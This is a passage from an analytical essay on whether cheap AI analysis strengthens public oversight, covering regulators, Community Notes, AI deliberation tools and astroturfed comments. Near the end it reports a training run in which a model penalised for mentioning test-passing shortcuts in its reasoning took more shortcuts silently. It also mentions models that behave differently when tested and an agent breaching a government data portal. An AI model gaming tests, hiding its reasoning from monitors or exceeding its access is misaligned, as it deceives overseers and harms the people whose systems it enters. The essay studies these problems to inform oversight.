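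The Act also blocks many suits that repeat what a news report or federal document has already disclosed, unless the whistleblower has independent knowledge that adds something substantial. Congress wanted to pay only for new information, so the Act is a poor fit for AI systems whose main strength is reading what is already public.

More suits would also add to the load effect, because the government has to investigate each one before deciding whether to take it over. The bounty exists only because the government lost money, so nobody gets a percentage for showing that an agency was unfair or that an AI company ignored its own safety policy. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that it is unconstitutional to let private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, and the government appealed.

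### Enforcement against AI companies

Governments face the same four requirements when they oversee AI companies, and the first, access to records, can be the hardest to meet. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government was told only in September, according to *Information Age*, an Australian technology magazine. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

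A government can't question witnesses or demand logs for an incident it doesn't know about. Australian law already requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold, but that rule mainly concerns the victim of a break-in rather than the company whose AI system carried it out. That company may have the best record of what happened and a strong reason to keep it private. Better analysis wouldn't have helped the government much during those three months, but a legal duty to report within days might have.

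The European Union imposes such a duty on the makers of the most capable AI models. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under a voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, this means within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The report goes to European authorities, though, so Australia couldn't count on receiving it.

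The AI Office also has unusually broad powers on paper. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and ask for access to their source code. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a company that refuses. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

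Only some parties can take concerns directly to the AI Office. Companies that build products on a model can complain to it about the model's maker, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office formal alerts. Members of the public have to start with a national authority.

The Office's staff may be the tighter limit. The Commission put it at more than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and several of its units work on research and innovation instead of enforcement. AI could help the other units read documents and run tests. But a company facing a €900 million fine can afford to dispute every step, and officials will have to defend their decision in court.

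The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has so far relied on companies' promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

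Auditors inside companies could add a good deal of staff to oversight, and they may see records that no outsider could obtain. But they have this access only because the company agreed to it, and a voluntary accord doesn't give them the power to penalise. It is also unclear whether auditors can be independent of the companies that hire them. The government might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception under consumer protection law, though it would first have to show what the company had promised. That may be difficult at the start, because the auditors are due by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls.

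## Does attention stay scarce when AI can read and argue for everyone?

An auditor's report changes nothing until somebody who can act on it reads it. Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He also argued that a computer or new department that handles information saves other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

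Oversight needs three kinds of attention. Citizens need time to learn that a road contractor overcharged them. Officials need time to read the complaint, hear the contractor's side and decide. And oversight often needs shared focus, with many people caring about the same matter at once. A council can ignore a thousand residents who complain about different roads in different months, but it may give way if they all complain about one road in the same week. A city can only have a few main topics of conversation at a time, however much its residents read.

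### Reading on people's behalf

AI can save citizens a lot of time. Suppose a council makes 2,000 decisions a year. A resident who spent five minutes on each would need about 167 hours. If an AI adviser read them all and picked the ten that mattered most to the resident, those would take 50 minutes. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes similar help with everything people read online.

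CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, launched Digital Democracy in 2024 to help reporters follow California's 120 state legislators. The database covers what legislators say in hearings, how they vote and who gives them money, and AI flags unusual patterns for reporters to look into. CalMatters used it to examine more than a million votes and found that Democrats, who hold the majority, voted "no" less than 1% of the time. Bills they disliked often died because members didn't vote at all.

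Few voters would have noticed this by watching hearings. But a good story doesn't show that legislators now behave differently. A fair test would compare them with legislators in a similar legislature that nobody tracked.

### The Habermas Machine

AI might also help people deliberate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

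In a typical session, five people each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and gave the group the winning statements. Members ranked them and criticised the favourite, which the system then revised.

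Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups to compare the system with human mediators. One person in each group was trained to mediate and offered a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

AI mediation also moved group members towards a common position. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, while it didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, gave similar results, though it left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear.

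The system mainly saved the mediator time, writing in seconds what took a person several minutes. Participants still spent about 15 minutes on each question. If a million residents discussed the road contract this way, they would spend 250,000 hours on it, or about 125 working years.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest how the system could handle larger groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. This would produce 111 statements, but each resident would need to check only the three that cover their own views. The proposal still needs testing. A statement written to please a large group may be short and bland, and it may be hard for anyone to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions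 is faithful to them.

Some critics object to aiming for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be structured towards consensus. In oversight, a statement that both the contractor's friends and critics can accept may leave out the overcharge.

### Delegates that take part for their owners

An AI delegate could also save participants time by taking part for them while they do something else. Krier's agents would bargain for their owners, and other proposals would have agents vote. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict people's views on policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models did better than a rule that assumed everyone supports all of their preferred candidate's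 proposals.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website they opened where AI agents deliberate on their owners' behalf. Each agent interviews its owner and keeps notes on the owner's views. It then joins debates, writes opinions and ranks possible group statements, often without the owner knowing. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent.

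Owners can correct their agents at any time, and the site sends them a weekly email with an action to review. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but similarities among the opinions give some reason to doubt it. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were generally more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, though only 33 opinions followed an interview. Longer notes on an owner didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The agents were probably adding some of the language model's own views.

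Users may accept this trade. Shahidi and colleagues expect people who use AI agents to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. But if users don't check those decisions, nobody knows how much quality they are giving up.

The statements that won on the site were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. The test covered only ten debates, but it suggests that even with a million delegates, a council might learn only what it already knew, such as that residents favour honest contracting.

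### Can a delegate apply public pressure?

Whether an AI delegate's attention can replace a citizen's depends on why officials respond to citizens. If a council must reopen a contract when 10,000 residents sign a petition, and the law lets delegates sign for them, delegates could supply the signatures overnight.

Officials usually have no fixed rule for weighing public pressure, so they look for signs of how much people care. A councillor who receives 10,000 letters about a road can infer that many voters care about it, because each spent half an hour writing. Letters from AI delegates take their owners no time, so they show only the software's estimate of what its owners want. Staff in American congressional offices have long said that they give more weight to individual letters than to identical form letters. AI can make every letter different, so officials can no longer use that distinction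 to judge how much the sender cares.

AI delegates might still influence elections. A councillor has reason to fear 10,000 voters whose delegates will remind them of the road contract on polling day, even if those voters never think about it before then. That would make rational ignorance less of a problem. But each person has only one vote, which also has to reflect their views on schools, rents and taxes, so an overcharge of twenty dollars will rarely decide it.

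Strikes, marches and boycotts require people to act themselves. An AI delegate could make a march easier to organise by finding out who would join if 5,000 others did, but its owner would still have to turn up.

### AI writers and human raters on Community Notes

AI does much of the writing for Community Notes, a system for correcting misleading posts on the social network X, but people still judge the notes. Volunteers propose short notes and rate one another's. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them, and X admitted the first AI writer that September.

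AI writers soon produced a large share of X's Community Notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight of them wrote 50.3% of the notes shown in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown.

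Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all found the AI's notes helpful more often, by about ten percentage points in the centre. Yet X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI's notes tended to arrive later and so got fewer ratings. These ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true.

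R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026 still needed more ratings. More raters wouldn't settle all of them. R Street classed 7,040 of the unresolved AI notes, about 31%, as short of raters, while the rest had support mainly from one political side. By X's count in June, 54% of all unresolved notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for showing a note. A shortage of raters therefore seems to explain about a third to just over half of the backlog, and disagreement much of the rest.

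AI has also made better use of the raters' time, so the limit that human attention places on the system isn't fixed. X's AI writer predicts which posts are worth a note, and it deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. Its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of the notes shown, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per note shown as other writers did. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

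AI writers waste some of this attention too. Raters most often complain that these writers' notes are unnecessary, for example because they correct an obvious joke. R Street Institute estimates that raters spent 6,900 hours on ratings that included this complaint.

Raters also tend to avoid difficult cases. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that hard-to-check claims attracted as many notes as easy ones, but those notes received fewer ratings. Raters were no more likely to call them incorrect, so the effort of checking seems to have put raters off. A note about the price of asphalt and the distance to a quarry might well get few ratings for the same reason.

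Asking people to do more than rate seems to reduce participation further. In February 2026 X introduced notes that an AI system drafts and then revises using raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, compared them with the other kinds:

| Who wrote the note | Share that X showed | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 14.1% | 12 |
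| People | 9.0% | 23 |
| AI, using people's suggestions | 1.8% | 5 |

The suggestions improved the notes, but only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Part of the gap may come from the choice of posts, since about three-quarters of the posts with these notes had no other kind of note.

X could clear the backlog by letting AI rate notes as well, much as the Habermas Machine predicts how group members would rank statements. But a note would then reflect a prediction of what people would agree on rather than their actual agreement.

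### More letters for officials to answer

Raters can ignore a note, but public bodies often have to reply to what they receive. In England, a council may have to spend up to 18 hours on a freedom of information request before it can refuse because of the cost. If AI cuts the time needed to write a request from two hours to two minutes, the council still has to do the same work on each request. A hundred extra requests a year could take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee.

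Most people who send AI-written letters to officials mean what they say, and some couldn't have written them without help. By late 2025 a British service called Objector was charging £45 to read a planning application, rank the possible grounds for objection and draft a letter. This helps residents who can't afford a planning consultant, but planning officers have to consider every valid point the letters raise. Schools in England have reported long complaints that parents wrote with AI, some citing laws that don't apply.

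Courts also have to deal with citations to cases that AI invented. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of decisions about false citations and similar errors, many in filings by people without lawyers. A judge or an opponent had to spend time looking for cases that didn't exist.

Better AI should reduce such errors but may not reduce the work. Daniel Stenberg, the curl maintainer, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. The share of reports that described real flaws had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. A few months later he said that good reports had largely replaced the nonsense, but there were so many that they took up hours of his day.

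Even a small increase in complaints can cause long delays. An office that can close 100 complaints a month will keep up if it receives 95. If it receives 110, its backlog grows by ten a month, and after three years a new complaint waits more than three and a half months before anyone opens it.

One response is to limit how much people can submit. The US National Institutes of Health capped grant applications at six per lead researcher per year from September 2025, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests that journals for research by AI systems require credits for each submission, which the systems' operators would earn by reviewing other work. He warns that this could encourage superficial reviews.

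Public bodies could charge a fee instead, but if it exceeded a resident's $20 stake, taking part would again cost the resident more than they stood to gain, which is the problem AI analysis was supposed to solve.

### What sorting by AI can lose

Officials can also use AI to read what people have written with its help. Caputo expects agencies to process large numbers of public comments this way.

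In 2025 the British government used an AI tool called Consult to group more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry by theme. This took about two hours and cost £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is about a second and a half per response, so they can't have read them all.

An AI summary that groups letters by theme works well when officials want to know which concerns are most common, but it can bury an unusual letter. If one resident has drilled into the road and measured the asphalt, the AI may count that letter as just another of 3,000 complaints about potholes. Officials could ask the AI to look for new evidence as well as common themes, though they would have to decide in advance what counts as new. They may also respond less strongly to a line in a table than to 200 angry letters they have read themselves.

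### Which shortage does AI ease?

AI saves the most time for citizens, because an AI adviser can read thousands of documents and mention only a few. It saves officials time only where it passes Simon's test of taking in more information than it puts out. X's AI note writer partly passes, because it withdraws weak notes before many people have rated them. A tool that helps every resident write a longer complaint fails, unless the office that receives the complaints can use AI to settle some of them as well as sort them.

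AI helps least with shared focus and could make it scarcer. Suppose each of a million residents has an AI adviser that picks ten of the council's 2,000 decisions to suit that resident. The average decision then reaches 5,000 people, half the number needed for the petition. A newspaper's front page would have shown one decision to most of the city. The advisers could instead show everyone the same ten decisions, but somebody would have to choose the ten, and the road contract might not be among them.

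## Can those being watched use AI to stay opaque?

The road contractor can buy AI at the same price as everyone else. It can use AI to answer a records request with as little as the law allows, choose the wording of its reports, or find people who will write to the council on its behalf. The $1.75 price for the inquiry is based on the contractor doing none of this.

### A contest between watcher and hider

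Suppose a watcher spends *W* dollars on analysis, a hider spends *H*, and both pay a price *p* per unit. The watcher then has *W*/*p* units and the hider has *H*/*p*. If the chance of exposure equals the watcher's share of all the analysis, it is

(*W*/*p*) / (*W*/*p* + *H*/*p*) = *W*/(*W* + *H*).

A fall in the price of analysis does not change the watcher's chance of success, because both sides pay the lower price. A watcher with $1 million facing a hider with $9 million has a 10% chance. If the price falls a hundredfold, each side buys a hundred times as much analysis, and the chance is still 10%.

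The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study firms that compete for government favours. The formula is convenient, but some alternatives are worse for the watcher. Hirshleifer studied contests in which the outcome depends on how many more units one side has than the other, and cheaper analysis widens that gap. Under a standard formula of this kind, a watcher's chance of winning falls from 10% to about 1% when the price halves.

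The two budgets also depend on what each side has at stake. Suppose exposure is worth *b* to the watcher and would cost the hider *v*, and each side spends until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit. Under Tullock's formula, the watcher's chance of success is then *b*/(*b* + *v*). A resident with $20 at stake, facing a contractor with $20 million at stake, has about one chance in a million. A million residents acting separately do no better in total, because each considers only their own $20 and spends less when others spend. An auditor who cared about the city's whole $20 million would have an even chance. When the contractor spends money to stay hidden, cheaper analysis therefore no longer solves the free-rider problem, although a publicly funded watcher still helps.

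### What could tip the contest

The tie depends on both sides getting equal value from a dollar of analysis, but checking may be easier than hiding. A false invoice has to agree with the delivery notes, the fuel receipts and the thickness of the road. Ten documents make 45 pairs that must be consistent, and a hundred make 4,950. An AI system can compare them all, and one mismatch may be enough to expose the fraud. The contractor can use AI to keep its own documents consistent, but it can't change the bank's records.

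Cheap tools also bring in new watchers. A contractor with $20 million at stake could always afford accountants and lawyers, so AI gives it less that is new than it gives a local reporter who previously had no help at all. The effect on the original 10% could be large:

| Change | Calculation (in $ millions) | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any fall in price | 1/(1 + 9) | 10% |
| A dollar of checking does as much as three of hiding | 3/(3 + 9) | 25% |
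| Three more watchers each spend $1 million | 4/(4 + 9) | 31% |
| Both | 12/(12 + 9) | 57% |

Finally, exposure is hard to reverse. If the watcher has an independent 10% chance of discovering a secret each year, the secret has about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of lasting ten years. One employee with a copy of the real accounts can reveal in an afternoon everything the contractor spent money to hide. The invoices also stay in the city's archive, so a contractor that gets them past this year's AI models also has to get them past those of 2030.

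These advantages apply mainly when the watcher has something to check, but several kinds of concealment change what the watcher gets to see.

### Withholding

AI can only read what somebody discloses. If the decisive record is public in a fifth of cases, a watcher's chance of success can't exceed 20%, however much analysis the watcher buys. A contractor can also claim secrecy in one letter, while a resident may need a year in court to challenge the claim.

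Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company that sells it treats its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but still let judges use the scores, provided that they received written warnings and did not treat a score as decisive. Yet the program is simple. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that anyone with statistical training could assess it if they had access, and that it predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. The court therefore lacked access to the method rather than the ability to analyze it.

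Secrecy of this kind is also the easiest to cure, since a court or legislature that can compel records can end it. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and offers the hypothesis that disclosure works less well as the systems become more capable. Some recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and having the model's full internal data doesn't solve that. Rost made all the ratings himself, and the arrangements that cover the most capable systems are also among the newest and weakest, which could explain the pattern equally well.

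Outsiders can sometimes check a secret method by studying its results. The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants later did, and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. But the comparison required the scores, which ProPublica obtained through a public records request.

Cheap AI analysis may also give institutions a reason to disclose less. American intelligence agencies have long argued that they may withhold harmless-looking documents because an adversary could piece them together, and the Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1985. When anyone can piece together a million documents overnight, a company or a council can make the same argument about its own files. How many will do so is hard to predict.

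### Writing for the machine reader

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish annual and quarterly reports, but they can choose the wording. Investment funds began using software to read these reports long before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Automated downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

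In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies write their reports differently when machines read them. They estimated each company's machine readership using automated downloads of its reports and the proportion of its shares held by investors that use AI. Companies with more machine readers wrote reports that were easier for software to process and used fewer of the words that software counts as negative.

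Bad companies might attract machine readers, or good news might explain the positive tone, so Cao and colleagues looked for a time when the way software measured tone changed. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Earlier lists came from general English and included words such as "tax" and "liability", which are routine in a company report. Investors adopted the new list in their software. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the words in the new list, compared with words that only the older lists treated as negative. A general improvement in business would not produce that difference. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test around the 2018 release of BERT, a language model from Google.

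The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside funding and in those with less reason to fear a lawsuit over a misleading report. In a 2020 working-paper version, Cao and colleagues also found that voice-analysis software rated executives as sounding more positive and excited at companies with many machine readers.

The study by Cao and colleagues is good evidence that the people being watched adapt to the method of watching, but weaker evidence that they succeed in hiding anything important. The companies changed their tone, but their profits and debts stayed in the accounts. Reports that software can read easily also help honest watchers. Cao and colleagues write in their summary that such adaptation can spread information better but can also lead to manipulation and collusion.

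Newer AI models are harder to fool by swapping individual words, because they respond to the meaning of a passage. But a company can run its draft through the same models its investors use and revise it until the summary is favorable. Popular AI models may give every company the same target to write for, as word lists did.

### Bulk

A contractor that must hand over its records can make them hard to review by including a million pages. At 30 pages an hour, one person would need about 17 working years to read them all. Lawyers have complained about this tactic for decades. AI should help the watcher more here than with any other kind of concealment.

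Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev studied a milder form of it in *Bloated Disclosures* (2023). They used ChatGPT's language model to summarise the section of annual reports where managers discuss results, and transcripts of calls with investors. The summaries were far shorter than the originals and had a stronger tone, so good news sounded better and bad news worse. The summaries also explained the share price reaction better than the full documents did, which means that much of the removed text had been obscuring useful information.

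Kim and colleagues then measured a document's bloat by how much it shrank. When companies published more bloated reports, their share prices reflected information less efficiently, and some investors appeared to know much more than others. That doesn't prove the companies padded the reports to confuse anyone, because lawyers add warnings to protect against lawsuits and a complicated business needs a longer explanation.

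A summary that tracks the share price well may still leave out a crucial sentence. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, notes in its public reports described its dealings with partnerships run by its finance chief, but few investors understood those notes. A general summary might have left them out. But a reader who asked an AI model to list every deal between the company and its executives would probably have found them within minutes. The watcher's skill in asking questions therefore becomes more important as reading takes less effort.

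The watcher also has a cost advantage. AI companies usually charge several times more for text a model writes than for text it reads, so generating fresh padding costs the hider more per page than searching it costs the watcher. Copying old padding is free, but software can recognise copies. Sheer volume remains a problem mainly where each document makes a claim about the outside world that someone has to check in person.

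### Manufactured voices

The people being watched can also try to influence the officials who decide. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee for each gas appliance and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Items on the board's agenda usually attract fewer than ten public comments, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules.

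The Los Angeles Times traced the comments through public records in a report that also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign using CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign, and nobody has established who did. The board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

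Whether AI wrote the comments is still in dispute. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company offers AI tools but did not use them in this campaign (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*). Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district did not conclude that AI had written the comments.

A more serious question is whether the named people had agreed to send the letters. District staff contacted 172 of them. Five replied; two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about theirs. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who answer such a query may well differ from those who ignore it. Some letters also looked odd, including one that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had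 written. But Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If 4% of them had clicked to send a letter, that would account for all 20,000.

It is also hard to tell how much the letters mattered. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the letters almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the platform had made "the ultimate difference", but he was advertising it in a sponsored article. By his count, almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so any of these pressures could have decided it.

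The Bay Area's air regulator is a rough comparison. It received emails opposing its own appliance rules through another company that advertises AI, and Takemura reports that ten people named as senders denied writing them. Sierra Club's *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation's strongest water heater standards* (2026) reports that the regulator went ahead with the rules in November anyway. Suspicious emails don't always work, though by then the Los Angeles story had given officials a reason to distrust them.

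The Los Angeles case best shows how cheaply a campaign can leave a regulator unsure what the public wants. The district couldn't establish who had written to it even after its staff investigated. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) asked prosecutors to find out who had paid for the campaign and whose names it had used without consent. Prosecutors can demand payment records and email logs, which the district could not obtain by asking.

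California's legislature responded with SB 1159, which passed with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists it as signed into law in September. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a "person" does not include an AI system for the purposes of public engagement with government. Two civil liberties groups objected that this creates barriers to participation but does little about fraud.

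A human consultant organised the Los Angeles letters, which carried the names of real residents. The letters were legitimate if those residents agreed to them and false if they didn't, regardless of whether AI or a person wrote the text. The district is considering a system that verifies each sender, which addresses consent more directly. But each check also discourages some real residents, and a campaign with a large budget can afford to guide its supporters through the checks.

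### When the watched party is an AI model

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the companies that build them check this text for misbehaviour, usually with the help of other AI models. One common kind is taking a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without working properly. Models learn from scores during training, so a company can lower the score when it catches a shortcut. It can also penalise what the model writes in its reasoning, such as a mention of a shortcut.

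Google estimated the effect of putting such pressure on the reasoning by analysing an existing training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

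Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, it took 126 at the end, about 46 silently. Silent shortcuts would have increased about fourfold, but someone who judged the training by the model's words alone would have reported a large improvement.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run with the penalty was small and was not part of any production model, so larger models may respond more or less strongly. The model's reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so it had become less informative but not useless.

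The model did not need to intend any deception. Training favoured whatever raised the score, and leaving out a few words raised it just as honest work did. The companies that Cao and colleagues studied could likewise improve the measured tone of their reports either by running the business better or by editing the text. When a penalty depends on a visible sign of misconduct, people have a reason to remove the sign as well as to stop the misconduct, and removing the sign is often easier.

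Penalties can still reduce the misconduct itself. Brazil's early satellite alerts missed forest clearings smaller than 25 hectares, and small clearings grew as a share of the total area cleared. But that total also fell steeply, because a landowner who wants a large pasture can't easily hide it from a satellite. Penalties work better when overseers measure the harm directly, as Brazil did by satellite, than when they rely on what the watched party writes.

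Overseers who must rely on such accounts can protect some of the people who give them from penalties. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The regulator gives up some penalties and in return learns about errors that nobody would otherwise have admitted. This works because most pilots' errors are accidental. A contractor that padded its invoices would have little reason to report itself, and a waiver for accidental violations wouldn't cover it.

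## Will AI-run operations grow faster than AI can explain them?

An institution that hides nothing can still become hard to follow if its AI systems do more each day than anyone can review. Suppose a city lets AI agents do its purchasing, and they negotiate with thousands of suppliers a day instead of signing a few large contracts a year. Every message is on file, and checking each one costs less than it used to, but there are far more to check.

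### The price and the bill

The cost of analysis to an overseer is

bill = price per unit × volume of activity × share inspected.

Suppose the price falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, and the overseer keeps inspecting the same share. The bill then falls by 62% if the volume rises fivefold, but increases by 54% if the volume rises twentyfold.

Most recent measures of AI activity are closer to the fivefold case. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's AI models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and companies in the third quarter of 2026, about 4.6 times the 7 billion of a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that saved changes on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month.

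Work that AI agents start has grown faster. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. (A pull request is a proposed code change that somebody normally reviews before it joins the program.) But agents also took over work that people used to start. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to just over 40%, so the total grew only to about two and a half times its March level. At that pace, the total would grow 6.5-fold in a year, and the cost of checking all of it would still halve.

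China may be an exception. Hale (2026) reports in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* that the country's AI use has risen a thousandfold, to more than 140 trillion tokens a day. If that took two and a half years, use grew about 16-fold a year, enough to raise the bill by a fifth. Tokens are a crude measure of what needs oversight, though, since a chatbot's soup recipe and a decision about somebody's benefits both use them.

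A bigger problem for the optimists is that the 13-fold fall in price applies to a fixed level of performance. If the purchasing agents improve every year, last year's model may no longer be good enough to check them. An overseer who always has to buy the newest model may see little or no fall in price, so a fivefold rise in volume would make the bill nearly five times as large.

Random sampling could help keep the cost of checking manageable. If 1% of purchases are faulty, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten faulty ones, whether the AI agents made a million purchases or a billion. An overseer who only wants to know how often the agents go wrong therefore doesn't have to check more purchases as the agents make more. Sampling is much less useful for catching a single disastrous purchase.

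The other is a levy. Suppose checking a piece of AI work takes a twentieth as much computing as producing it, and the overseer and the city pay the same price for computing. Checking all the work then always costs 5% of what the city spends on running its agents. If that spending rises from $1 million to $1.54 million, the cost of checking rises from $50,000 to $77,000, and a 5% levy still covers it. An overseer with a fixed budget of $50,000 would have to cut the share it inspects by about a third. Oversight may therefore depend more on whether anyone can make the operator pay for it than on the price of AI.

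### What one official can read

A levy can't make people read faster. An official who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day can read 90,000 words. If 10,000 purchasing agents each write 10,000 words a day, their logs come to 100 million words, which must be condensed about 1,100-fold for the official to read them in a day. At that ratio, a 300-word account of a disputed purchase shrinks to about a quarter of a word. A summary therefore has to leave out nearly all of the accounts rather than just shorten them, and if the logs grow fivefold in a year, it has to leave out about five times as many.

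Somebody must choose what to leave out. As with public comments, officials can't list in advance everything worth keeping, so the AI model makes much of that choice.

The official can check what the summary left out by reading raw logs for an hour a day, which is enough time for 50 randomly chosen passages of 300 words. If 5% of the omitted passages should have been in the summary, the official has a 92% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If only one in a thousand should have been included, the chance is 5%. Spot checks will expose a sloppy summary quickly, but they may take weeks to catch one that omits only rare, important passages.

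People may not need to follow most of this activity. Chan and colleagues compare AI research assistants to higher-level programming languages, which let people write complicated software without looking at the machine instructions. They also point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. But programmers can ignore machine instructions because the software that produces them very rarely makes a mistake, and AI purchasing agents have no such record yet. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who stop doing the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors in it.

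An imperfect AI assistant can still help people understand more than they would on their own. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a model they knew was unreliable. The people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

### Checking can be easier than producing

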